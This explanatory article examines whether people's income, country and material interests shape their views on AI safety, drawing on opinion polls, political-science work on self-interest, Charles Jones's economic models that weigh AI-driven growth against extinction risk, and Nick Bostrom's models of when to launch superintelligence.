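# Do living standards and material interests shape views on AI safety?

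## What the claim says and how it can be tested

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, up to loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. The term also covers the policies proposed for that purpose, which range from compulsory testing of new models to a halt in development. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might bring much faster growth and better medicine, but it might also carry existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

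People disagree about how serious these dangers are and how much growth or convenience to give up to reduce them. One explanation is that a person's views depend on their standard of living and their material interests. Standard of living is measured by GDP per person or the UN's Human Development Index for a country, and by household income for an individual. Material interests are what a person stands to gain or lose in income, wealth, work, health or security. This claim is about where opinions come from and leaves open whether they are correct. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may have a financial reason to think the risk is small and still be right.

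### Caution as privilege, caution as self-defence

People make the material claim in two versions, which point in opposite directions.

In the privilege version, caution about AI is a luxury of people who live comfortably. Payal Arora (2025), in *The privilege of pessimism*, contrasts Western despair about digital technology with the hope of young people, most of whom live in the Global South and have come online through cheap phones and data plans. Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, gives examples in *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, an interview with the development policy magazine D+C. Children whose parents can neither help with homework nor pay a tutor can ask a chatbot, and Afghan women whom the Taliban keep out of schools can use one to educate themselves. The tools make mistakes, but these users often have no alternative. "Pessimism is a privilege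 for those who can afford to despair," Arora says in the interview, adding that the most pessimistic people are often well off. Arora told Ahram Online in *Fear is a privilege* that people have different reference points, with Westerners dwelling on what they might lose and people in poorer countries on what they might gain.

This argument is useful to companies that sell AI. James Manyika of Google told a conference in September 2026 that the Global South was more optimistic about AI than the United States, and pointed to advances in diagnosing disease and translating languages (Capelouto, 2026, *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says*). Scholars of development have objected to the argument. A reply on the blog of the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester holds that powerful actors steer digital technology to consolidate their control,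 and that the damage it does is not an accident of well-meant projects. If that is right, poor people have material reasons for caution, and the optimism they express in surveys may not reflect their interests very well.

In the threat version, caution comes from the people whom AI threatens. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, says that many Americans, judging by the last twenty years of technology, doubt that they will be among the winners. An essay in UnHerd compares office work today with manufacturing towns fifty years ago, where factory closures also destroyed unions, apprenticeships and whole local economies. It predicts a similar political upheaval.

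The two versions are hard to tell apart because they can make the same prediction. A well-paid translator in Germany is comfortable by world standards, and AI threatens her trade, so both versions predict that she will be wary. Finding that she is wary therefore does not favour either version. A useful test has to separate comfort from threat, for instance by comparing people on the same income whose jobs AI affects differently. Researchers can also change the perceived stakes directly. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* did this with a survey experiment that gave people information about how technology would affect different kinds of work.

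### Four things that pollsters measure

It also matters what "wary" means. Polls on AI ask about at least four different things.

Sentiment is a general feeling about AI, such as excitement or concern. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five American surveys. When Quinnipiac University pollsters asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good. So the share of Americans who were "positive about AI" that year was 9% or 34%, depending on the question.

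Belief about catastrophic risk is a judgement about what might happen. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival; 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes the total of 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That reading is fair but limited, because the question measures degree of concern and specifies no probability or date. One person who answers "somewhat concerned" might put the chance at one in ten, and another at one in ten thousand.

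Policy preference is what a person wants done, and a person can want one policy while rejecting others. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parliaments discuss AI and work, reviews research in which citizens express separate preferences about slowing technological change, regulating AI, protecting work, speeding up digitalisation and investing in skills. Workers who face automation tend to support compensation for those who lose out, but do not necessarily support public investment in training.

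Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote or political attention. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, though the issue has not become strongly polarising. They also recorded whether respondents signed online petitions, because telling an interviewer that the government should act takes no effort.

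Answers to one kind of question are weak evidence on the others, because an answer may not reveal the reason behind it, and people with the same reason can still answer differently. A man with a serious illness might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still want development to speed up because he hopes it will lead to a treatment. His neighbour might think talk of extinction is silly but want strict rules because she fears losing her call-centre job to AI. A general question about concern does not distinguish between such people. In a poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), the most common worries included lost jobs, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors, and a respondent with any of these worries would count as "concerned".

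Careful surveys measure different attitudes to AI separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), on American attitudes, has separate scales for concern about particular applications, support for further development, the balance of benefits and risks, and expected effects on areas such as jobs and healthcare. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, tests perceived risk as one possible influence on people's preferences about regulation, alongside occupation, ideology and trust. Because the survey measured risk perceptions and regulatory preferences separately, it could show that perceived risk strongly predicted those preferences, while the estimates for occupation were close to zero.

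This is relevant to the privilege version. Arora's evidence covers how people feel about tools they use for homework and health advice. It does not show whether a hopeful user in Nairobi would oppose safety tests on the most powerful models. Arora also thinks that the tools must be safe and that too few companies hold too much power.

### Country, household and occupation

"Better off" can describe a country, a household or a job, and each involves different interests. People may hope that AI will make up for their country's shortage of doctors, or fear that the profits from AI will go abroad. A household with savings can survive a year without wages, and one that owns shares gains when AI companies do. For jobs, the usual measure is occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up.

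Earlier machines mostly displaced manual and routine labour, but Heinrich and Witko expect AI to transform the jobs of white-collar professionals in particular, so a household can be both prosperous and highly exposed. Exposed workers may lose or gain, since software that can draft a contract may replace a lawyer or let her take twice as many clients. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, found that people in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution and more inclined to the mainstream right, which would be surprising if they expected AI to harm them.

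The easiest mistake is to move from one level to another without noticing. Surveys find that people in richer countries are on the whole more pessimistic about AI, as the Economics Observatory notes, and it is tempting to conclude that getting richer makes a person warier. The inference is an ecological fallacy: the error of inferring how individuals differ from how groups or countries differ. Invented numbers show how it goes wrong. Suppose these are the shares of people who favour AI:

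| | Poorer half | Richer half | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Rich country | 30% | 50% | 40% |

In the rich country 40% of people are favourable, compared with 65% in the poor one. Yet within both countries the richer half is more favourable than the poorer half, by ten points in one and twenty in the other. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures differences between countries and the second measures differences between richer and poorer people in the same country.

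Larger samples do not help. Suppose a researcher pools people from both countries without recording nationality and sorts them by income, and even the poorer half of the rich country earns more than the richer half of the poor one. The bottom half of the sample is then the poor country (65% in favour) and the top half is the rich country (40%), so the researcher reports that support falls as income rises. But from lowest income to highest, support in the four groups is 60%, 70%, 30% and 50%, which means it rises with income within each country and drops only between them. Income alone cannot explain that drop, so something else about the countries must produce it, perhaps their newspapers, their mix of jobs or their trust in government.

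The fact that richer people are keener also doesn't show that a country will grow keener as it develops. Researchers can avoid both errors by estimating two relationships separately: how a person's view varies with their income relative to their compatriots', and how a country's average view varies with its average income. Real data resemble the invented table in one respect, since better-off people within a country are often keener.

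### How much self-interest usually matters

Political scientists spent decades studying whether people's opinions depend on their material interests before AI became a political subject. The typical study picks a policy, identifies the people who would gain or lose from it, and checks whether their views differ from everyone else's after accounting for party and ideology. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the American research in a 1990 chapter, *Self-Interest in Americans' Political Opinions*, and found that the differences were usually small. In *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy*, Lau and Heldman (2009) found a similar pattern in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Throughout the period, symbolic attitudes (durable loyalties such as party and ideology) predicted views on guaranteed jobs and incomes and on national health insurance much better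 than measures of self-interest did.

Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, point out that the classic study of American voters in the 1950s gave self-interest a key role in views on social welfare. They write in ProSocial World that they "disagree sharply" with the later consensus. The dispute is partly about method. Suppose low pay moves a worker to the left, and being on the left then leads the worker to support public health insurance. In a model that holds ideology fixed, the whole effect will appear to come from ideology. The same problem will arise in studies of views on AI, because values and trust may also depend on a person's circumstances.

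Both camps can accept that the effect varies. In *When Self‐Interest Matters*, Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001) ran experiments within a national survey on three issues, including Social Security reform. People followed their own interest more when their stake was clear, or when the interviewer had just prompted them to think about personal costs and benefits. People without a clear stake were more open to sociotropic arguments, which concern the effect on society as a whole, according to Wikisum's summary, *Chong, Citrin, and Conley*.

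Haselswerdt (2020), in *Carving Out*, separated self-interest from sympathy with one's own group by using proposals that exempt people above a certain age from a cut, so that two otherwise similar people face different consequences. Older Americans whom a proposal exempted from cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly, responded as self-interest predicts, and so did younger people just too old to benefit from a hypothetical student debt relief scheme. Cavaillé (2023), in *When Material Self-interest Trumps Fairness Reasoning*, similarly finds that people set fairness aside and follow their material interests on redistribution when the stakes are transparent and high. Party loyalty does not necessarily prevent this. *Party over Pocketbook* followed Danish public employees during a dispute over their own pay in which their party opposed them, and found that the party's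 stance weakened their pursuit of their interests but did not reverse it.

The influence of material interest may also depend on how far ahead people are looking. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* argues that material interest should weigh more in judgements about the near future because it is concrete, while values should weigh more in judgements about the distant future.

So self-interest should shape opinion on AI where the stakes are large, visible, fairly certain and close at hand. The data centres that run AI systems come closest to meeting all these conditions. Voters can see the buildings and read their electricity bills, and Fortune (2025) reported that the link between the two helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey in the November 2025 state elections.

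Jobs meet the conditions only partly. The stakes are large, but Boffa and colleagues found that people know little about AI and automation, and many workers cannot tell whether they will gain or lose. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of their 1,041 British participants direct experience of generative AI. Those participants felt no more at risk themselves and liked the technology better, yet they moved left politically and gave more support to progressive social policy. The researchers interpreted this as concern for others outweighing self-interest, though people may also see the national economy as a sign of their own prospects. The fieldwork dates from mid-2023, and the University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, noted that self-interest could return once the winners and losers became clearer.

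In a small experiment, *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology* (Dollman, 2025) randomly assigned 178 Americans to be told that AI would move people like them either up or down the income ladder. Those told they would move up were almost twice as likely as the others to call AI important and a force for good. Their broader economic ideology did not detectably change. With so few participants and no control group, this is weak evidence at most, but it fits older research showing that a personal stake, once explained to people, affects their view of the issue itself before it affects their wider politics.

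Existential risk fits the conditions worst. The stake could hardly be larger, but it doesn't appear on anyone's bills, and experts disagree about how likely it is and when it would happen. Unlike a Medicare cut, it also exempts no one. Rich and poor would both die, so an interest in survival cannot by itself divide them. If material position divides people on this risk, it must be because they differ in how much they would gain if AI went well, or in how much that gain would be worth to them given what they already have.

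## Why richer people might accept less risk: the economic model

Economists can state precisely why a gain from AI might be worth less to someone who already has a lot. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines that society can run a very capable AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g, say 10%, but has a probability δ, say 1%, of killing everyone. Society must decide when to switch the AI off.

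### Weighing growth against survival

After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society chooses T and takes the gamble, and if it survives, everyone consumes c every year from then on. Let u(c) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and let death have a utility of zero. Society then wants the T that makes this as large as possible:

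e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount on future years multiply the whole expression, so neither changes the best T.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c). The benefit is gc of extra consumption, each unit of which adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as δu(c) is no larger than gu′(c)c. Dividing both sides by δu′(c)c turns this into

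v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life to a person, measured in years of that person's own consumption. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so Jones puts v(c) in the United States at about 6. If an AI brings 10% growth at an annual risk of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, which is more than 6, so the AI passes the test. At an annual risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, and society should leave the AI off.

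How long to run it depends on what happens to v(c) as people get richer. That turns on relative risk aversion, γ, a number for how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as a person grows richer. With γ = 1, a 10% rise in consumption adds the same utility at every income. With γ = 2, it adds half as much utility for someone twice as rich. Jones takes the usual formula for utility in macroeconomics and adds a constant, ū, which fixes how much better it is to be alive than dead:

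u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The value of a year of life is then

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or ū + log c when γ = 1

For any γ of 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption. A richer person gets more utility from a year of life and less from an extra dollar, so they would give up a larger multiple of their annual spending for another year. When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling, ū, so even infinite consumption is worth only a limited risk.

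If average US consumption counts as 1 and v(1) is 6, then ū must be 7 when γ = 2, and v(c) = 7c − 1. When γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + log c. With 10% growth and an annual risk of 1%, the AI should run until v(c) has climbed from 6 to 10. Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
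| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, which requires a 55-fold increase in consumption. At γ = 2, a 57% increase is enough. If the annual risk is 2%, the answer is zero years in every row. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table can't be used to judge how dangerous AI is, but it does show how much the answer depends on γ.

### The same gamble at different incomes

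Jones infers from the shape of v(c) that people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living, because they get more out of extra consumption. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from Stanford's business school, Jones says that an extra thousand dollars is worth a great deal to a poor person and less to a rich one.

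Jones deduces the risk a person would accept if they cared only about their own consumption and survival, knew g and δ, and had the assumed γ. Real people may not meet any of these conditions, and Jones did not survey their views on AI.

The condition v(c) ≤ g/δ gives a highest acceptable annual risk of g/v(c). With 10% growth for everyone, it works out as follows:

| Consumption | v(c), γ = 2 | Acceptable annual risk | v(c), γ = 1 | Acceptable annual risk |
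|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 2.5 | 4% | 5.3 | 1.9% |
| US average | 6 | 1.67% | 6 | 1.7% |
| Twice the US average | 13 | 0.77% | 6.7 | 1.5% |

With γ = 2, the poorest of the three would accept about five times as much risk as the richest. With γ = 1, the gap nearly vanishes because 10% growth adds the same utility for each of them. The only remaining difference is that the richer person has a slightly better life to lose.

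Income gaps are far larger between countries. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed nations. At a fiftieth of US consumption and γ = 1, v(c) is about 2.1 and the acceptable annual risk is 4.8%, nearly three times the American figure. So even the milder assumption, γ = 1, implies a real difference in acceptable risk between very rich and very poor countries. Under the stronger assumption, γ = 2, the formula gives a negative v(c) at that income, which would mean that death is better than life. The results stop making sense well before incomes fall that low. A year of life should be worth at least that year's consumption, because people must be alive to consume anything, so v(c) should never fall below 1. With γ = 2, it does so below about $11,400 a year. The version of the model that makes income matter most therefore gives no sensible answer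 for much of the world's population, including many of the people whose optimism Arora describes.

### Who receives the growth

All of these figures are based on the same growth for everyone. Suppose instead that the owners of AI systems keep most of the gain, and the person on half the average gets only 2.5% a year. With γ = 2, the highest risk that person should accept is 2.5% divided by 2.5, or 1% a year. The average person, who still gets 10%, should accept up to 1.67%, so the poorer person is now more cautious.

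The ranking flips if the poorer person's growth is below about 4.2%. With γ = 1, it flips below 8.8%, so a slight disadvantage in growth outweighs the effect of being poor. Someone on twice the average would accept the same risk as the average person only if their growth were almost 22% a year (with γ = 2). Growth that fast is hard to imagine for a salary but easier to imagine for a founder's shares.

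Some people may expect AI to make them poorer. For the German translator whose trade AI threatens, g could be negative. In that case no positive risk satisfies the condition, so she should reject the gamble whatever her income.

The model can therefore support either version of the material claim. If growth raises everyone's income by the same percentage, comfortable people are more cautious, as in the privilege version. If growth bypasses people on low incomes or takes their jobs, they are more cautious, as in the threat version. Jones's remark about the poor holds only on the first assumption, and whether AI's gains will spread that evenly is an empirical question. People's opinions depend on the share they expect to get. A worker who has watched twenty years of growth go to other people has some reason to assume a low g for themselves.

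This also suggests one possible reason why better-off people within a country are often keener on AI, the reverse of what the model predicts under equal growth. They may expect a larger share of the gains. But the income pattern alone cannot confirm this, because richer people also differ in education, use of AI and trust in the companies that make it.

### When AI also cuts death rates

So far the only prize has been consumption. In a second model, Jones lets AI improve health as well. Society now faces a yes-or-no choice with a single probability of extinction at the start, so the percentages below are total risks and are not comparable with the annual ones above. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows at 10%. For γ = 2 and average US consumption, the value of the future is proportional to

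7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the annual death rate and 0.01 is the discount on the future, net of births. The first term is the value of living at the ceiling of utility, and the second subtracts the shortfall from having only finite consumption.

The total is 325 without AI and 342 with it. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving it is better than 325/342, or 95.1%, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even if AI were productive enough to make consumption infinite from the first day, the total would rise only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year, the total rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk to 29%.

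The jump occurs because longer life and extinction are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units". Both change the chance of being alive in a given year. A fourth television adds little utility for someone who already has three, whereas another decade of life adds a full decade of utility.

For people on other incomes, dividing the second term by c gives their cutoffs:

| Consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
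|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 10% | 33% |
| US average | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice the US average | 2.4% | 27% |

The poorest person's cutoff is four times the richest person's in the first column, but only about a fifth higher in the second. The gap in percentage points shrinks less, from 7.6 to 6.2, but it moves to higher risk levels, where it would seldom cause disagreement. If everyone puts the risk at 5% and AI only raises growth, the poorest person accepts the risk, the richest rejects it, and the average person narrowly rejects it. If AI also halves death rates, all three accept it, and they would disagree only if the risk were between about 27% and 33%.

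Income matters less here because halving the death rate is worth nearly as much, relative to the rest of life, to a rich person as to a poor one. People would instead divide according to how much their own health stands to improve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument about when to develop superintelligence on a comparison of these gains.

Like the growth result, the health result depends on who benefits. If the new treatments reach only people on average incomes and above, the risk cutoff stays at 10% for a person on half the average income and moves to 29% for the average person. The result also rests on the generous assumption that AI halves death rates, which means an average life of 200 years. Jones does not estimate how likely this is. Part of the effect comes from population growth. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean more people, and its social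 planner counts their welfare too. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year and counts future years as much as present ones. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50%, so the large cutoffs do not depend on a population that keeps growing faster.

The benefit of AI also depends on how much the economy would grow without it. In the first model, consumption stops growing once the AI is turned off. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the AI period, and in one case, with γ very close to 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. This could be decisive for poorer countries. Poverty is a reason to accept more risk only for people who have no safer way out of it, and some poorer countries grow quickly by adopting existing technology. In the second model, with no change in death rates, a person on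 half the US average has a cutoff of 10%. If their country would grow at 6% a year without AI, the cutoff falls to 2.5%, which is below that of the average American.

### Safety as a luxury good

The link between wealth and caution is older than the debate about AI. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) set out to explain why the share of resources Americans devoted to health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They argued that extra consumption within a year has diminishing returns while extra years of life do not, so it makes sense for people to spend a growing share of income on staying alive as they get richer. Most of their projections put the optimal health share for the United States above 30% by the middle of this century. The argument depends on the constant ū, which economists usually leave out because adding a constant to utility has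 no effect on a choice between goods such as apples and pears, though it has a large effect on a choice between living and dying.

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) applies the idea to dangerous technology. In the simplest version, each generation decides whether to do research, which usually raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. Poor generations take the risk, but if γ is 1 or more, a later generation is eventually rich enough to stop. In a fuller version, researchers can also invent things that save lives, and consumption growth may slow without stopping. Jones points out that the share of American research spending devoted to health rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, which fits the theory, though other causes could have produced the same rise.

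Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) extends the argument to human extinction. In its model, the risk grows with the world's total consumption and shrinks with its total spending on safety. Under moderate assumptions, the risk first rises and then falls as the world gets richer. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy it but too little wealth to be willing to spend much on protection. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner summed up Jones's result as "safety is a luxury good", which in economics means that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer.

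If that is right, growth can be a safety policy. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that where risky technology already exists, further development can lower the total risk, partly by producing technical solutions and partly by making a planner richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that such models treat policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world. Many governments and companies decide separately, and a rich population's wish for safety may never influence the people who build the systems.

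The premise that safety is a luxury is also open to question. In Jones's framework, it holds only if the value of life rises by a larger percentage than income. A 1% rise in an average American's consumption should raise the dollar value of a year of life by about 2.2% if γ = 2, and by about 1.2% if γ = 1. Economists have estimated this number, the income elasticity of the value of life, by asking people what they would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or by measuring how much extra dangerous jobs pay.

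Most estimates that compare countries are lower than γ = 2 requires. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (VSL stands for the value of a statistical life) recommends an elasticity of 1. It also recommends testing results with 0.5 among high-income countries and 1.5 among poorer ones, since the true elasticity may fall as income rises. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys and found an elasticity of about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for lower-income ones. The evidence for γ = 2 comes mainly from changes over time. Jones cites two studies in which the value of life rose roughly twice as fast as income.

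Jones's ranking holds only if the elasticity is above 1, which the OECD thinks possible in poorer countries. If it is exactly 1, v(c) is 6 for everyone, and rich and poor accept the same risk for the same growth. If it is 0.5, v(c) falls as people get richer. Someone on twice the US average would then accept an annual risk of about 2.4%, and someone on half the average only 1.2%, which reverses the order in the income table. These elasticities come mostly from comparisons between countries, so applying them to households within a country risks the ecological fallacy again.

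These estimates all come from small risks to individuals. Jones applies them to extinction by treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are the same for someone who cares only about their own survival. Jones grants that many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk at every income.

On balance, the economics gives fairly weak grounds for expecting richer people to be more cautious about AI. The prediction holds only if γ is high, growth is equal and there is no great medical benefit, and the best cross-country estimates of the value of life don't support a γ as high as 2.

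### What self-interest would pay for safety

Each cutoff is the highest risk a person would accept if the only alternative were no AI at all. Someone who would accept a 4% annual risk in return for fast growth would still prefer 1%, and might also want strict testing or be willing to spend a lot to improve the odds.

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that someone will develop AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

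The best amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, as well as on people's willingness to pay. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in about a third, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

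All of these figures leave out future generations. Jones concludes that underinvestment in safety is "already implied by a selfish perspective", so people can have a material interest in AI safety without being altruists or worrying about the distant future. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Material position still affects how much to spend. If income stays the same but the value of life is $5 million instead of $10 million, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 8.3%. At $15 million, it rises to 20.2%. If v(c) increases with income, poorer people would want to spend a smaller share of what they have. Even 8.3% is far more than current budgets. In an interview by Gilson (2026), Jones suggests spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and calls the right amount "way bigger than anything we're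 spending now".

In the interview, Jones uses a prisoner's dilemma to explain why safety falls short even if selfish people would gain from much more of it. Each AI company keeps racing because it reasons that the others will race ahead even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are. Households are in a similar position. A rich family can buy a safer car, but it cannot buy itself a lower risk of extinction, because its spending would protect everyone else equally and barely change its own risk. It can pursue that safety effectively only through politics, in the form of taxes, regulation or international agreements, and the result depends on what large numbers of people believe and want.

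## Age, illness and poverty as reasons to want AI sooner

In Jones's model, the prospect of longer life raised the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption did. Bostrom (2026) makes longer life the basis of his argument in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if they care only about how long and how well they live. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

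The paper takes a person-affecting moral view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is a disaster because it kills everyone alive, not because it prevents later births.

### From whether to when

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

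(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk of death. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, and it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. It also assumes that the treatments will reach everyone and that nothing else will lengthen life much.

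The next model allows waiting. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and let safety research reduce it at a rate r. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

p × r > (1 − p) × m₀ − m₁

The left side is how much each year of waiting reduces the risk. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the value of the year of ordinary life lived in the meantime.

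Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Bostrom's formulas then give these results as the assumptions accumulate:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
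| Extra years also have diminishing returns | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of distant centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, since each year of waiting is then a year of the worse life. Diminishing returns reflect ordinary caution, as few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

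The best wait is short when research progresses either very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Under the first set of assumptions, anyone facing a starting risk below about 19% should launch at once. In a fuller model, safety research speeds up when researchers can study the finished system, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways in which a badly run pause could backfire, and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

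### Who should be in a hurry

These figures are for an average person, but Bostrom points out that people's interests differ. Old and sick people may die before a delayed launch. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Other things equal, those who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should therefore prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

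The formulas also show how large the differences might be. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, and the 3% discount, the best wait is:

| Years left without AI | If life becomes twice as good | If life becomes four times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 40 | 6.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 20 | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 3 months | No wait |

If a successful launch would lift everyone to the same standard of living, poor people would gain more because they start lower, so they belong in the right-hand column. In this model, though, poverty matters less than how long someone has left to live. Poverty brings the best launch date forward by a year or two, while having 10 years left instead of 60 brings it forward by six to eight. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better, someone with 40 years left would do best to wait 3.6 years.

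The table probably understates how patient the young should be. It uses the same risk of dying for every year, but a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the launch is supposed to provide. Waiting a decade would barely reduce that person's life expectancy.

Bostrom argues that poverty is a reason to want AI sooner even though poor countries have younger populations, because the difference in average age is too small to cancel the difference in life expectancy. Life expectancy at birth in the richest and poorest countries can differ by more than 25 years. The gap is much smaller in the years that people now alive have left, but according to Bostrom it doesn't close. The paper gives no figures for this smaller gap, so this claim is less secure than the calculations around it.

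Prioritarianism, the moral view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, would settle this conflict of interests partly in favour of those with reason to want AI sooner. If half the population should want a launch in three years and the other half in eight, and the first half is worse off, a prioritarian would move the compromise date towards three years. Bostrom concludes that the best date for society as a whole is probably earlier on this view than if everyone's interests count equally.

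The size of the shift depends on who counts as badly off. Counting people with few years left as worse off gives extra weight to the old and makes the date earlier, while counting people who have lived only a short time so far as worse off gives extra weight to the young and makes it later. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. Two people aged 10 and 20 have a disease that will kill them both at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

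Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, young people can expect to live longer than most of today's old people because medicine will keep improving. This measure therefore also favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and Bostrom leaves the answer open.

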